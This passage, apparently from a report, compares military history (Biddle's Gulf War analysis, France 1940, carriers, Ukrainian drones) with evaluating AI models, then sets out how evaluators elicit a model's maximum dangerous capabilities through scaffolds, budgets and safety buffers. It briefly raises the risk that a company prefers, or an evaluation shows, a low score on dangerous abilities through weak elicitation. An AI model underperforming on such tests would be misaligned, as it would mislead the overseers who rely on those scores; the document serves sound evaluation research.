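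In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, while leadership, morale and surprise also remained important. Biddle and Long attribute the different result on numbers partly to method, since Rotte and Schmidt looked at which side won and included more than 200 battles from before 1900.

Both findings could be correct. Suppose an army of 100,000 fights an army of 50,000 and each loses 10,000 soldiers. The loss exchange ratio is 1, so the larger army has no advantage by that measure. But the smaller army has lost 20% of its strength, compared with 10% for the larger, so it is more likely to have to retreat.

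Other studies also find that material strength plays a large part in victory. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) found that relative military capability predicted which country wins a war better than wealth or democracy did. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) found that control of the air significantly raised a country's chance of winning the decisive battle in conventional wars between 1932 and 2003. But air superiority depends on good pilots, maintenance and planning as well as hardware.

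Grauer and Horowitz (2012) designed *What Determines Military Victory?* to test the modern system itself. They recorded only victory or defeat, and only in battles they considered decisive. The study is therefore more relevant to who wins than to Biddle's question about 1991, which was how many soldiers the winner loses. Choosing decisive battles also requires knowing how the war ended, and it leaves out the long series of indecisive battles that often come before them.

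### Unreliable data and circular reasoning

Biddle and Long, like Rotte and Schmidt, relied on a database that a private organisation compiled for the US Army. In 1984, Army reviewers checked 159 entries from eight battles in the database and judged 67% of them wrong and another 18% questionable. The Army later corrected known errors, but a 1997 review found that 48 of 419 twentieth-century entries counted the same fighting twice.

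Biddle and Long removed these duplicates and compared 33 other values with official histories. Six were off by 20% or more. The selection of battles is also narrow, since about 85% involve the United States, Israel or Germany.

Errors like these make it harder to detect real effects. Random mistakes in troop counts, for example, tend to make the estimated effect of numbers too small. Biddle and Long acknowledge that the errors weaken any finding of no effect, including their own about numerical superiority.

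Another objection is that historians may call an army skilled because it won, which would make it trivially true that skilled armies win. Some of the statistics are open to this objection, because the Army's database includes subjective ratings of factors such as morale and surprise, and the people who wrote them could have known how each battle ended.

Biddle and Long avoided these ratings, but their substitutes have other faults. They treated a recent coup as a sign of bad relations between soldiers and politicians. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* objects that a country may have no coups either because its officers accept civilian rule or because a dictator controls them through fear.

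The Gulf War case is much less circular. An observer can see that a tank is behind a pile of sand, or that an outpost has sent no warning, without knowing who won. The mock battles in California also help, because the opposing force is known in advance to be highly trained. But that force also knows the terrain well, so its victories don't measure the effect of skill alone.

Forecasts made before a war would be the best test, since nobody could adjust their judgement of skill to fit the result. The Dupuy Institute reports that Biddle calls the record of predictions based on force employment "poor". The rival methods also have a weak record. According to the same article, nobody has found empirical support for the well-known rule that attackers need three times as many troops as defenders.

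### How strong a claim survives?

The Marines' low losses with older tanks, the mock battles and the simulations all support the claim that the same weapons can produce very different results depending on how both sides use them. None of this evidence requires us to judge skill by the outcome. Forecasts based only on the number and quality of weapons can therefore be badly wrong.

Biddle's claim that advanced technology magnifies differences in skill is plausible but less certain. The mechanism at 73 Easting is clear, but the estimates of the effect's size come from eight scenarios of that one battle. The further claim that new weapons make little difference when armies are equally skilled has weaker support, because none of those scenarios tests it.

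We have no good basis for ranking the way forces are used above weapons or numbers in general. Rotte and Schmidt found that numbers help armies win. Biddle and Long did not find that numbers affect losses, but this is weak evidence against Rotte and Schmidt's finding. A forecast based only on skill could also have been badly wrong in 1991. When simulated without thermal sights and control of the air, the Americans lost 40 vehicles instead of two, although they fought with the same skill against the same badly prepared defenders.

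## How did new doctrine change what existing weapons could do, and is AI similar?

Biddle's simulations of the Gulf War compare good and bad use of the same weapons at one moment. AI evaluators also have to consider that someone may find a better way to use a model after testing. Armed forces have often found new uses for weapons whose performance was already known. Well-known examples are the German campaign in France in 1940, American aircraft carriers between the world wars, and drones in Ukraine.

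### France and Germany in May 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. Few people had expected this. Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018) quotes Hanson Baldwin, military editor of The New York Times, who wrote that experts had long called the French army the "best in the world".

The equipment seemed to justify that opinion. The table's figures for armour and guns come from *miguided attention on tanks power* (2014), a post on a defence blog, and those for radios and fighter aircraft from Corum's *A Clash of Military Cultures* (1994).

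| | Germany | The Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 2,440 | about 4,200 |
| Artillery pieces | about 7,400 | about 14,000 |
| Maximum tank armour | 13–30 mm | 30–60 mm on all but one model |
| Usual tank guns | 20 and 37 mm; some tanks had only machine guns | mostly 37, 40 and 47 mm |
| Tanks with radios | all | in the French army, only heavy tanks |
| Motor vehicles | 120,000 | 300,000 in the French army alone |
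| Top speed of a main fighter | 575 km/h (Me 109) | 510 km/h (the French Bloch 152) |

An inspector judging only the tanks would have expected the Allies to win, or at least to hold out. Germany's methods made up for much of its tanks' weakness. Germany put its tanks into ten panzer divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery and engineers. It sent seven of them through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where French commanders thought a large attack unlikely.

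A German tank with a gun too weak to fight a French tank could draw it towards the division's anti-tank guns. The newer German tanks had a crew of five with one job each, while the commander of a French tank also had to load the gun, which left him less time to watch the battle. France had several armoured divisions too, but scattered many of its tanks in small groups to support infantry.

Corum considers communications the largest gap in ground equipment. Between 1923 and 1939, the French military spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment, and one of its largest radio programmes supplied the fixed fortifications of the Maginot Line. The German army had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as the French, according to a HistoryNet review of a book by Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian.

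German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French seldom acted in less than two or three days. By then, the Germans had often moved on. When Maxime Weygand took over the French army during the campaign, his headquarters had one telephone, and its operator went to lunch from noon to two every day.

German commanders also gave their subordinates a goal and let them choose how to reach it, a tradition dating from the nineteenth century. Some subordinates went further than their superiors wanted. Erwin Rommel, who led a panzer division, switched off his radios during one night advance so that nobody could call him back.

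### The legend of a finished doctrine

Frieser's *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (2022, first published in 1995) argues that German leaders expected battles that would last for years, as in the First World War, and planned their army and economy accordingly. It rejects the common explanation that the victory came from a doctrine called "blitzkrieg", or lightning war, which Germany had worked out in advance and built its army to carry out. The word "blitzkrieg" was rare in Germany, and it became popular as an explanation after the event.

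The German plans support Frieser's argument. The first plan was a frontal attack through Belgium, with the main attack on France to follow only in 1942. The army's leaders repeatedly rejected the proposal to break through in the Ardennes, and Hitler adopted it less than three months before the invasion.

In Rees and Tooze's interview *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze says that the army's 1936 plan gave a larger share of spending to fortifications than to mobile armoured units. In December 1939, Hitler's priority was to triple ammunition production, not to build more tanks. Even the breakthrough at Sedan, on the far side of the Ardennes, was mainly the work of infantry and artillery with conventional weapons.

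The plan could also have failed. On 13 May, German columns were stuck in a 250 km traffic jam, and Allied aircraft could have done enormous damage if they had found it. Germany still lost about 800 tanks in the campaign, a third of those it began with.

A way of fighting can exist before anyone has written it down as a doctrine. That is one reply to the HistoryNet reviewer, who objects that Frieser describes a fast, daring campaign that sounds a lot like blitzkrieg. The German army had spent years practising using radios, combining different arms and delegating decisions, but it had no settled view of how much these habits could achieve together with tanks against a strong opponent. Most German generals thought the final plan irresponsible, so even a spy who had read all their documents would probably not have predicted the result.

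Equipment still mattered a lot, especially in the air. Corum estimates that the French air force was about three years behind the German one in developing and fielding aircraft, and that France had only one paved runway in 1939. Air Force Magazine gives the two countries about the same number of combat aircraft, while Corum gives Germany more. Tooze thinks Germany had a slight advantage, mainly because it took the risk of committing its whole air force to the first assault.

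An inspector who compared radios and aircraft as well as tanks would have had some warning, so the campaign doesn't show that doctrine matters more than hardware. But no list of equipment would have shown how slowly French headquarters reacted or how far German officers would go on their own initiative.

### Aircraft carriers between the wars

In the 1920s, the US Navy had aircraft carriers but had not settled how to use them. An aircraft's specifications gave its speed, range and bomb load. They suggested uses such as scouting for battleships and protecting them from other aircraft, and many officers expected carriers to do little more.

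The Navy found other uses for carriers through a cycle of games and exercises, which Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, describes in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*. American strategists had identified Japan as the main rival in the Pacific as early as 1905, so they could study a particular opponent in a particular ocean. Officers at the Naval War College first played out a war with model fleets, which gave them ideas about how carriers might fight. The Navy then tried these ideas with real ships in large exercises called Fleet Problems, and officers analysed the results.

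In an exercise in January 1929, the carrier Saratoga left the main fleet with a single cruiser and launched its aircraft at the Panama Canal from an unexpected direction. The umpires ruled that the attack had destroyed the canal's locks. Later that day, they ruled that aircraft from another carrier, the Lexington, had sunk the Saratoga. The exercise showed that a carrier could attack on its own and that it was in great danger once enemy aircraft found it, neither of which would appear in a table of speeds and bomb loads.

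Practice also changed what a single ship could do. Under Joseph Reeves, who commanded the Navy's aircraft squadrons from 1925, the first American carrier, the Langley, went from operating about a dozen aircraft to about 40. Its crew did this mainly by launching and landing aircraft faster and by parking them on the deck. An inspector who measured the ship accurately in 1925 would still have underestimated the number of aircraft it could operate by a factor of three.

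New methods also needed people with the power to use them. Daniels credits Admiral William Moffett with bringing aviators into the regular officer corps so they could rise to command carriers and fleets. He also used the results of experiments to persuade senior officers that carriers were offensive weapons.

Daniels contrasts this with Japan, which had equally modern carriers but, in this account, failed to develop senior officers with aviation experience and missed the carrier's value. That contrast is oversimplified, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with six carriers operating together, so at least some of its commanders understood well what carriers could do.

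Daniels also acknowledges that luck played a role. The loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor arguably forced the US Navy to rely on carriers, and risky Japanese ship designs contributed to the American victory at Midway in 1942. Aircraft also improved greatly in the same period. The exercises are good evidence that realistic trials can reveal uses that specifications don't, but they don't show how much of the carrier's wartime success came from better methods rather than better aircraft.

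### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both the weapons and the methods are still changing. Cheap drones there include small quadcopters that watch the enemy or drop explosives, and "loitering munitions", which circle until an operator finds a target and then crash into it.

The argument that drones have transformed the war is based largely on their low price and on how fast both sides improve them. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, cites open-source counts of about 2,800 strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, up to mid-2024. Each Lancet costs $30,000–35,000, and many of the targets cost several million dollars.

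Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% for the Lancet. Even if the true rate were 10%, each hit would cost about $350,000 in munitions, still far less than many of the targets. The full cost of destroying a target is higher, because a strike usually also needs a reconnaissance drone and its crew, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target.

Ruzic thinks how quickly a weapon improves matters as much as its price. When operators report a problem, such as too little range, the Lancet's manufacturer responds within weeks, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use. Ukraine also adapts quickly, because volunteers raise money for urgent needs and programmers work close to the front. By spring 2025, Ukrainian forces had flown more than 1,000 combat missions with Bumblebee drones, which can steer themselves in the last stage of an attack. Ukraine's defence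 minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, expects that robots will eventually do all the fighting.

Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, argues that drones have not produced a new way of war. In *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026), he accepts that drones now kill more people on the battlefield than any other weapon. But he says they have mainly replaced artillery and infantry that Ukraine lacks, and the result has been a stalemate. Drones can't capture and hold ground. Carter expects real change only when armies combine them with tanks, infantry and artillery under a new doctrine.

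The dispute is partly about what counts as a transformation. Carter looks for a decisive breakthrough, which drones haven't brought, and compares them with the machine gun, which didn't bring one in the First World War either. But the machine gun did change how armies fought, even though it made attacks harder. If changing how armies fight is enough, drones have already transformed the war, because they make movement near the front extremely dangerous.

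Neither view supports judging drones by their specifications alone. A Lancet's price, range and explosive charge were easy to establish, but you couldn't tell from them how well reconnaissance crews would find targets for it, or how quickly each side would modify its drones and counter the other's. A test from early 2024 could have been out of date by that summer.

Some also doubt how far Ukraine's experience applies elsewhere. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) reports that critics think Ukraine's successes depend on Western intelligence, steady supplies and skilled operators, which a start-up can't easily reproduce. Ruzic thinks other armies can copy parts of Ukraine's approach, but not the threat to national survival that makes people accept its risks.

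### Who can adopt a new method?

After 1942, many countries could see how carriers worked, but very few built fleets around them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences with "adoption-capacity theory", which holds that who benefits from a military innovation depends on two requirements.

- **Financial intensity** is how much money the innovation takes. It's lower when each unit is cheap or when civilian industry already makes the technology.
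- **Organisational capital** is how well an organisation can absorb change. Horowitz expects more of it in organisations that spend on experiments, define their purpose broadly and haven't had decades to harden their routines.

Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and organizational change. A navy has to pay for the ships, train pilots and deck crews, and let aviators compete with battleship officers for command. Nuclear weapons cost a lot, but a state can usually fit them into an existing air force or missile force. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet several old and experienced armed groups never adopted it, which Horowitz attributes to their established ways of operating.

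When an innovation mainly needs money, rich countries should keep their advantage. When it mainly needs organisational change, a poorer but more flexible rival can overtake them. An innovation that needs little of either should spread quickly, so its inventor's lead should be short.

A case from the nuclear arms race fits the theory. In the early 1970s, the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads that could each strike a separate target. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that American policymakers assumed the Soviet Union could not match them for a generation. It caught up quickly, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. The Soviet missile force needed little reorganisation to use the new warheads, so engineering was the main obstacle to adopting them.

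The theory is harder to apply before the event. If analysts call an organisation flexible because it adopted an innovation, they can't then use that flexibility to explain the adoption. Horowitz's indicators, such as an organisation's age and spending on research, reduce this problem because they can be observed in advance, but they are rough. The theory is also more useful for judging who can adopt an innovation than whether the innovation is any good.

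### Weapons that disappointed

Famous successes are a misleading sample, because people write fewer books about weapons that nobody found a good use for. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes several such weapons. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021. The barrels wore out fast, the rate of fire was low, and ships didn't have enough electrical power.

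Thinking about how a force would use a weapon can also make it look worse, as it did with the airborne laser. This laser, mounted on a Boeing 747, was supposed to shoot down missiles just after launch. A former Secretary of the US Air Force suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. But as Defense Secretary Robert Gates pointed out, using it would have required large, slow aircraft to circle inside enemy airspace.

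New doctrine can also do harm. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes how the US Army reorganised itself in the 1950s to fight with tactical nuclear weapons, replacing its traditional regiments with five "battle groups" per division. The groups were too small for long combat, and the weapons were politically unusable. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions.

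Planners have also been too pessimistic. In 1977, a US government audit criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users hadn't formally established a need for it. In 1991, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today, GPS is part of nearly every American vehicle, ship and aircraft. This fits the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

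Hickman (2020), in *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human*, uses a count by Biddle to argue that technology is a poor guide to victory. The technologically superior side won eight of the 16 wars between 1956 and 1992 for which Biddle had data. With so few wars, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Strong countries may also have fought under harder conditions, for example far from home against opponents who cared more about winning. The count is good evidence that better technology doesn't guarantee victory, but we can learn little from it about how much technology helps.

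According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy, the historian who studied casualty rates, found that fitting a new weapon into tactics and organisation had mattered much more than inventing it. Nuclear weapons were a possible exception, since they altered the balance of power without any new tactics. Dupuy found only six tactical systems in history, from Alexander the Great's to Germany's in 1940, whose weapons and methods matched well enough to win decisively with few losses. If good matches are this rare, most new weapons will be less effective in practice than they could be, at least for a long time.

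### Where AI resembles these cases

A model's value, like a tank's, depends on how well it fits the method. The recursive scaffold raised one Qwen model's scores on long inputs and lowered another's. People also find good methods after the tool exists. Tanks were first used in battle in 1916, to protect infantry, and Carter recalls that the Allies took until 1918 to learn to combine them with artillery, engineers and aircraft. Researchers likewise discovered step-by-step prompting two years after GPT-3 appeared.

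Several writers on defence have made such comparisons, though they mostly ask how armed forces should adopt AI rather than what testing a model can miss. In *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (2022), Daniels argues that new technology transforms war only when militaries also develop new operations and organisations. On that basis, Daniels judged AI unlikely to reshape war in the near term. Hickman reached a similar view in 2020. Both judgements predate nearly all of today's AI agents, so they are weak evidence about current systems. However, the argument that technology alone isn't enough doesn't depend on these forecasts.

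*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* distinguishes "artifactual" technologies, such as a gun or a laser, which provide a physical ability, from "architectural" ones, which organise abilities that already exist. The shipping container is only a steel box, but it transformed freight by letting ships, cranes and lorries work together. An AI model's scaffold is also architectural. It takes little effort to change, and it can make a large difference without any new physical ability.

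The same article also describes an AI system that was trained to find missiles using images of a single missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles seen almost from above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. A good score under the conditions it was trained on would have been a poor predictor of its performance in the field.

### Where the comparison breaks down

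Unlike most tasks in AI benchmarks, battles have an opponent. Much of Germany's success in 1940 came from the slow French response, and the same advance might have ended in disaster against a faster enemy. A bug in a program doesn't react when an agent tries to fix it. If a scaffold reliably helps with such bugs, it will probably help with similar ones, so AI evaluators can predict the effect of a scaffold better than military planners can predict the effect of a doctrine.

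This difference disappears when people use AI against each other. One military system had learned to recognise people by the way they move. A squad of US marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree and turning somersaults for more than 300 metres. Defenders against hacking and fraud can also change their methods, so an attacker's new scaffold may lose some of its value once they understand it.

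A second difference is that new AI methods can spread faster than new military doctrine. The US Navy took about two decades to build its fleet around carriers, because it had to train people and change who got promoted. A scaffold is software that anyone with access to the files can copy in minutes. Under Horowitz's theory, a new scaffold should spread fast, because it often needs little money and, for a single skilled user, almost no organisational change. The history of slow military adoption is therefore no reason to expect years of warning before a dangerous method becomes common.

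Large organisations still face the old obstacles. A hospital or software company that adopts an agent may have to change who checks the work and who takes responsibility for it. After programmers adopted AI tools, software releases rose much less than the amount of code written, which suggests that such changes lag well behind the technology. The same scaffold can therefore reach individual users immediately but take years to change what a large firm produces.

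Unlike a tank, which can't design its own doctrine, a model can write a scaffold or instructions for itself and other models. On LongCoT-mini, for example, Claude Code wrote the advice that helped GPT-5.2 use the recursive scaffold. Daniels wrote that devising new plans and concepts remained a human responsibility, but that is no longer entirely true. A better model may therefore improve results both by doing the task better and by finding better methods. But models don't always manage themselves well, as GPT-5.2 showed before it received that advice.

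Training can also build a method into the model. Users once had to request step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, but developers now train models to do it, so a test with a plain prompt includes the method's benefit. Designers can build the next tank to suit a new doctrine, but practising the doctrine doesn't change the armour of an existing tank. In AI, methods that start as doctrine keep becoming part of the equipment, though training doesn't always absorb the whole method, as the attempts at distillation showed.

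### What the history can support

The three cases support the modest claim that an accurate description of a tool can be a poor forecast of what people will achieve with it. Even the tool's owners may not know what it can do, as the German generals' doubts illustrate. The failed weapons show that people can also overestimate a tool, so it would be wrong to assume that every model has large hidden abilities that the right scaffold would reveal.

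Historical cases can't show how large the effect is for AI. Each of these wars happened once, equipment and methods changed at the same time, and no one can test how the invasion of France would have gone if every French tank had had a radio. But AI researchers can run the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds, as often as they like. Where such experiments exist, they are much better evidence than any analogy with tanks or carriers.

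The comparison is most useful where no one has yet run an experiment, because it suggests what to try. More than a decade before the United States entered World War II, American officers discovered uses for aircraft carriers by giving the ships to crews with a goal and an opponent and studying what happened, rather than by measuring the aircraft more precisely.

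## How can evaluators test for what a model could do in use?

Evaluators need different tests to measure how a product will perform in typical use and how much a skilled user could get from the model. A bank that plans to give its programmers a coding agent can test a single setup under realistic conditions, but a government worried about cyberattacks has to search for the best setup an attacker could build.

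### Testing a product as people will use it

To forecast how a product will perform, an evaluator tests it with the same model, scaffold, tools and budget that customers will get. Model rankings from another scaffold may not apply. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a web navigation benchmark, where the interval is wide (0.004 to 0.58). Even on CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues got a very different ranking with Claude Code, so good agreement between some scaffolds doesn't guarantee it for others.

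Evaluators should also use real tasks and real users. In the medical study, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with the models. The bank could take tasks from its own list of unfixed bugs, randomly choose which ones programmers may use the agent on, and count the fixes that pass review. It should assign the tasks itself, because participants in METR's second trial held back work they didn't want to do without AI.

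Small tests are unreliable even when they are otherwise well designed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks out of 15. But when the researchers repeated a Claude Sonnet 4.6 run without changing anything, the model solved 13 tasks instead of 11. With 15 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

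### Searching for the most a model can do

In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation. The evaluator first gives the model good tools and basic training in following instructions, then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and an easy fix works on almost any task. For example, the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses for ethical reasons.
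- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

Combined with the later evidence on scaffolds and budgets, the guidelines suggest the following procedure:

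1. Choose the threat or use. State who the user is, what counts as success, and how much skill, time and money the user has.
2. Split the tasks into a development set for trying out improvements and a test set for the final score.
3. Run several different scaffolds on the development set, each with several token budgets. Include the model developer's own product and a plain command line.
4. Read the failed runs and sort the failures.
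5. Fix the spurious failures and try to fix the others, then run the tasks again. METR's guidelines let the evaluator stop once the spurious failures are gone and either no major type of failure remains, or the five most important types have had attention and new ones keep appearing.
6. Run the best arrangement on the test set. Fix any spurious failures that appear there, but leave the real ones.
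7. Report the score at each budget, the exact arrangement, the reason for each remaining failure, and the time and money spent on the search.

The separate test set guards against the overfitting that may have inflated the best LongCoT-mini score. If an agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator has probably tailored the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

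How evaluators treat spurious failures can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 for real reasons, and fails 20 because the scaffold crashed. Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator may count the crashed runs as successes, which gives 60%, or fix the fault and rerun those tasks. If the agent then solves half of them, as it did with the other 80, the score is 50%. The higher figure may be a reasonable precaution in a safety test, but it would mislead a buyer.

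The sorting also leaves room for judgement, and a company might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. METR therefore treats it as a warning sign if removing or repeating runs makes the score much lower. Large differences between runs of the same task are another warning sign. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 may be running into a fault in the task or sometimes scoring well by luck.

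When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. Failures that seem real can also turn out to be spurious as people find new fixes. GPT-5.2 tended to write brute-force code on LongCoT-mini, which could have been mistaken for a limit of the model until a page of advice reduced it. METR has since also measured time horizons in Claude Code and Codex, which addresses one weakness of relying on an evaluator's own scaffold.

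The effort reported in step 7 helps readers judge how far the search had got. Suppose two teams each work for 40 hours and record their best score every ten hours. One team's scores are 20%, 31%, 35% and 36%, and the other's are 12%, 19%, 28% and 36%. Both end at 36%, but the second team is still improving quickly and would probably score higher with another week.

An independent team can then try to beat the result. METR recommends this to check the evaluators' statement that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. The team should have a goal and the freedom to choose its own methods, much as American crews did in the fleet exercises.

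### Leaving room for better methods

Even a careful evaluator has less time than all the people who will use a model after its release, and so may get weaker results from it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python environment and a file editor. They limited each run to 50 messages and two million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

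The better scaffolds on that leaderboard often used more computation and had instructions written specially for the benchmark. Some of the 29-point difference therefore comes from tailoring to the test and would not carry over to other programming work.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast how well future models would perform at each level of elicitation. They first used a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. In tests on past data from 38 models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date.

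Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with little elicitation, and 87% with the best available. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, scored 80.8%, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). This is much closer to the higher forecast, but it is one result from one model, and contamination may have raised scores on this benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts could be too low because they left out the growing use of test-time compute.

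Weak elicitation can also delay a warning. The same study's forecast had models reaching 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation but only in January 2028 with weak elicitation. An evaluator using the simple scaffold would notice that level of ability almost two years late. The dates are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the earlier one runs from October 2025 to September 2027.

Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer is meant for this problem, and the two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give an idea of its size. In log-odds, the rise from 33% to 62.2% is

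$$\ln\frac{0.622}{0.378} - \ln\frac{0.33}{0.67} \approx 1.21.$$

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if skilled users could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks with it. If those users could improve on the developer's result by 1.21 in log-odds, they could reach 80% with a model that scores about 54% in the developer's test. The developer should then have its protective measures ready when a model reaches 54%.

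No single buffer will suit every model and task, because the gain from elicitation varies widely. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think the difference was small because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap between known scores may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to find better scaffolds.

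Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to set a buffer in advance. Its early safety policy included a sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped both in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. It replaced them with a more general requirement to match the effort potential adversaries would make.

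In the same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation. Its log of policy changes gives two examples of missing techniques, step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated what its models could do was low.

### When cheaper tests are enough

A thorough search is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 to run an agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, or $3.26 per task. At that price, running every task ten times with each of five scaffolds at three budgets would take 7,500 runs and cost about $24,000. Longer tasks cost more because they need more tokens.

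To save money, Ndzomga tests new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task, the amount of information the result gives about its ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 5%. A task that every agent fails or every agent solves doesn't help to rank them.

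On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Ndzomga also tested it on agents whose scaffold had not been used in choosing the tasks. For these agents, the correlation between the short test's ranking and the full benchmark's was 0.90 to 0.98 on the six benchmarks where the comparison was possible. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the tasks in the short test also count towards the full score.

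Absolute scores were much harder to predict. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the short tests explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the earlier data could include agents with the same scaffold, but 65% for agents in a new scaffold.

These stable rankings are consistent with the finding that changing the scaffold can reorder the models. Ndzomga ranks whole agents, each a model plus a scaffold, and asks whether fewer tasks would produce the same ranking. A short test could correctly show that model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another.

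An evaluator can therefore use short tests in steps 3 to 5 to find out which scaffold works best. For the final claim about a dangerous ability, the evaluator needs the full set, because the rule leaves out tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier agents solved, and those are the most likely to reveal a new ability. Ndzomga also advises against the method for claims about absolute capability, and for benchmarks with too few tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode had only four such tasks out of 65.

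### Published evaluations lag behind

Many published evaluations test models that are no longer the best available, with settings that readers can't reconstruct. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to classify papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named models in applied fields such as medicine, law, programming, education and science. They placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

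The strongest model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

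The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When a paper didn't give the date of its tests, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed they took place 180 days before publication. If the tests took place earlier, the best model available at the time was weaker and the true gap is smaller. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But researchers who report dates may be more careful to choose recent models, so that figure may be too low for papers in general.

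Poor reporting makes the age of the models a bigger problem. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether that mode was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader could take a failure by an old model without tools as evidence that no AI system can do the task.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a newer model. They propose publishing results with a 13-item checklist for recording settings such as the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

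### What developers and regulators require

The best-known rules for testing dangerous abilities began as voluntary company policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has no specific requirements for scaffolds, tools or elicitation, and mentions elicitation only in its history of earlier versions. The company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. It must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

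Regular reports give Anthropic a chance to consider how new methods affect older models, but the policy doesn't require a new test when somebody publishes a better scaffold. The October 2024 version came closer by requiring a full reassessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements".

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains. The company plans to combine tests that it can run often with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

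A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's most dangerous ability as dependent on its setup. It states that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Test results are also worth checking after release. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly.

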